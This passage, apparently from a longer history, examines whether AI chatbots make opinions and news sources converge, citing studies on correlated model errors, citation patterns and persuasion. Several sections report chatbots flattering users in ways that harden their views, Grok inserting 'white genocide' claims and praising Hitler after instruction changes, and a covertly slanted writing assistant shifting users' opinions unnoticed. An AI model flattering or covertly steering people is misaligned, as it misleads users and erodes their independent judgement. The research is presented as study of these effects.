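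The economist Lionel Page expects the reverse. In *Power to the laypeople!* (2026), he opens with Didier Raoult, the French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19 and answered critics by citing his own credentials. Page thinks AI will reduce experts' market power. The two forecasts conflict less than their titles suggest, because a patient with a chatbot might defer to the balance of medical opinion and also stop deferring to one confident doctor. That would benefit experts as a group but hurt some of them.

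### Why the answers might be alike

The case for convergence rests on how companies build and run chatbots. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a very large amount of text. Companies use much the same text because there is only one public web, and The Argument notes that newspapers and academic publishers are greatly over-represented in that text. The largest sources in one widely used collection were Google Patents, Wikipedia, the document site Scribd, the *New York Times* and the PLOS scientific journals. Developers then train the model further to give helpful and cautious answers, which usually means staying close to mainstream expert opinion. The researchers who do this work move between the same few companies.

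Convergence matters more because so many people use chatbots. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Few companies can afford to train a competing model, so a start-up that offers a new chatbot often runs it on another company's model. Convergence is also harder to see from outside than it was when newspaper chains and television networks gave many people the same material, because a chatbot writes a new answer for each person.

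The Argument concedes in a footnote that billions of people can use the same few models for different ends, such as asking for the strongest case for opposite conclusions. It replies that getting different answers does not mean having different producers. This reply applies the distinction between outlets and original sources, made at the start of this history, to chatbots as a new kind of outlet.

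### How far models agree

Kelsey Piper, a journalist at The Argument, put the same 15 questions to ChatGPT, Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek. She found that they expressed similar liberal and secular values, even in languages whose typical speakers do not hold those values. Fifteen questions are too few for firm conclusions, but the similarity is more interesting because one of the models is Chinese.

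For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked each of 25 models 50 times for a metaphor about time. Nearly all of the 1,250 replies were versions of two ideas, that time is a river and that time is a weaver. This is the strongest sign of convergence, because such an open-ended request has no correct answer that would explain the agreement.

When a question has a correct answer, agreement between models is good if they are right, so *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, looked at cases in which two models were both wrong, across more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the two gave the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of these cases. With three wrong options to choose from, independent errors would match only about 33 per cent of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different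 companies had built them. Checking one chatbot's answer against another's is therefore a weaker test than it seems, much as finding the same report in a second newspaper was for a reader in 1900.

### What chatbots cite

Chatbots that search the web also select which newsrooms to draw on. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), Kai-Cheng Yang analysed more than 65,000 answers from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity models. Of the some 366,000 citations in those answers, 9 per cent were to news outlets. The news citations were heavily concentrated on a few outlets, most of them left-leaning by the study's measure, and the models rarely cited sources of low credibility.

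The companies' models favoured different outlets, however. Two people who ask different chatbots about an election may get answers based on different newspapers, so chatbots as a group narrow the range of sources less than each does alone. The people in the data had volunteered to compare AI systems, and their questions may not be typical.

People may never open the sources that chatbots cite. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 42 per cent of those who use chatbots for news said they always or often click through to the original source, but records of behaviour suggest that people click less. The Pew Research Center followed Americans' Google searches in March 2025 and found that people clicked on an ordinary result in 8 per cent of visits when an AI summary appeared and in 15 per cent when none did. They clicked on a link inside the summary about 1 per cent of the time. Newsrooms depend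 on visits to their sites for advertising and subscriptions, so chatbots and AI summaries may reduce the number of original sources even if they quote them accurately.

### What users learn and what they come to believe

Lennart Luettgau and colleagues surveyed 2,499 people in Britain for *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025). They found that about 13 per cent of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 general election. They then ran randomised trials with 2,858 people, in which some researched political issues with a chatbot and others searched the internet. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by about the same amount, across different issues and models.

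The result is evidence against the fear that chatbots would spread false beliefs, but it does not support the hope that they would do better than a search engine. It also does not show whether chatbots make opinions more alike, because people can learn the same facts about immigration and still disagree about how much of it they want. The nineteenth-century argument was weak for the same reason.

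Some experiments show chatbots moving people towards mainstream views. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans each discuss with GPT-4 Turbo a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average and was still lower two months later. Few television programmes or fact-checks have worked as well. But the researchers had instructed the chatbot to argue against the theory, and the participants had agreed to the conversation. Someone who asks a chatbot to help write a post about the same theory might have a very different experience.

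If people all move the same fraction of the way towards a chatbot's answer, their opinions become more alike even when the answer is slanted, so a narrower gap does not mean they are better informed. For example, if two people start at 20 and 80 on a scale of opinion and each moves a tenth of the way towards an answer of 50, they end at 23 and 77. If the answer is 60, they end at 24 and 78. The gap shrinks from 60 to 54 in both cases, but in the second the average moves from 50 to 51.

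The calculation assumes that everyone gets the same answer and gives it the same weight. To find out whether real opinions are converging, researchers would have to follow many people for months and compare users with similar non-users. The closest evidence so far comes from surveys. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) discusses an article that used data from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, to support the view that social media polarises and AI does the opposite. As a counterpoint, the post cites reports of "AI psychosis", in which long conversations with a chatbot seem to have strengthened people's delusions.

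### Flattery, memory and lack of interest

The most serious objection to the forecast of convergence is that chatbots tend to agree with whoever is talking to them, which researchers call sycophancy. This happens partly because companies train models on people's ratings, and people rate agreement highly. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it had become too flattering.

Steve Rathje and colleagues measured the effect of flattering chatbots in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), with 3,285 participants and four political subjects. People became more extreme and more certain after talking briefly to a flattering chatbot, and less so after talking to one that challenged them. Participants preferred the flattering version and considered it unbiased. In the calculation above, such a chatbot would repeat each person's opinion back in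 stronger form, which would widen the gap.

Users can produce a milder version of the same effect even when the software doesn't flatter them. Nikhil Sharma, Q. Vera Liao and Ziang Xiao found in 2024 that people who researched a disputed subject with a conversational search tool asked more one-sided questions than people who used an ordinary search engine. Someone searching by keyword might type "nuclear power safety", while someone in a conversation is more likely to ask for confirmation of what they already think, which encourages selective exposure.

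Matthews's main reason for doubt is sycophancy. He suspects that it affects a minority of users, after they have given the chatbot a great deal of context, and that the threat of lawsuits will push companies to reduce it. The first point is less reassuring now that companies have added memory, which carries information about a user from one conversation to the next, and personal agents read a user's email and calendar before they answer. Because context now builds up by itself, a system that "behaves basically the same way for everyone" until someone gives it context is becoming rare. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* raises the same risk for news, but adds that chatbots can also introduce people to a wider range of views.

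When researchers had language models reorder YouTube's suggestions, the ranking favoured agreeable videos until the researchers asked for broader views. Whether chatbots make people's opinions more alike or more divided may therefore depend more on a company's instructions than on anything inherent in language models.

Others doubt that chatbots will matter much either way. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that most people will go on seeing little political news, and that AI will reinforce existing habits more than it changes them. The Reuters Institute's figures fit this. Only 10 per cent of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier, and in Britain the figure is 4 per cent. The share of people who are very or extremely interested in news has fallen from 59 per cent in 2021 to just under 46 per cent. Those who use chatbots for news are mostly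 enthusiasts who already follow many outlets, so chatbots add to their sources instead of replacing them, a pattern Prior also found with cable.

The objection is weaker for people who use chatbots without thinking of it as following the news. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a tariff will raise the price of a car gets a political answer without looking for one, much as viewers once watched the networks' newscasts because nothing else was on.

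### One mistake for everyone

If chatbots do converge, the danger is that they converge on something false. Lazanski and Stiff (2026), in *AI and the Future of Finding Information*, point out that a search for Thomas Jefferson returns thousands of results, while a chatbot gives one authoritative answer. They also warn that Russian disinformation is entering chatbots' answers about Ukraine. Publishing large numbers of web pages for a few models to draw on may now be cheaper than persuading many editors, as propagandists once had to do.

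Chatbots do not necessarily make the same mistakes. In 2025, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries had journalists check more than 3,000 answers about the news from four assistants, and 45 per cent contained at least one significant problem. Gemini's share was 76 per cent, more than twice that of the others, which suggests that many of the problems came from how it handled its sources. Newer models have since replaced all four.

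A company can also introduce a slant into a chatbot's answers, by accident or on purpose. In May 2025 Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers on unrelated subjects, and its maker blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. In July, after the company told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, Grok praised Hitler. The Argument takes these failures as evidence that models are hard to pull away from the mainstream of their training text. They also show that one edit reaches every user at once, a reach no single newspaper owner had in 1900.

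Users noticed Grok's grotesque lapses within hours, but a mild slant is harder to spot. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,500 people to write a short text on whether social media is good for society. Some were given an AI writing assistant that favoured one side, without being told. Their texts shifted towards that side, as did their own views in a survey afterwards, and most of them did not notice the bias.

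Users in a large city can compare a chatbot's answer with reports from several newsrooms. In the 238 American counties with no local source of news, a chatbot asked about the county board has little to draw on except official statements, and residents have no local reporting to check its answer against.
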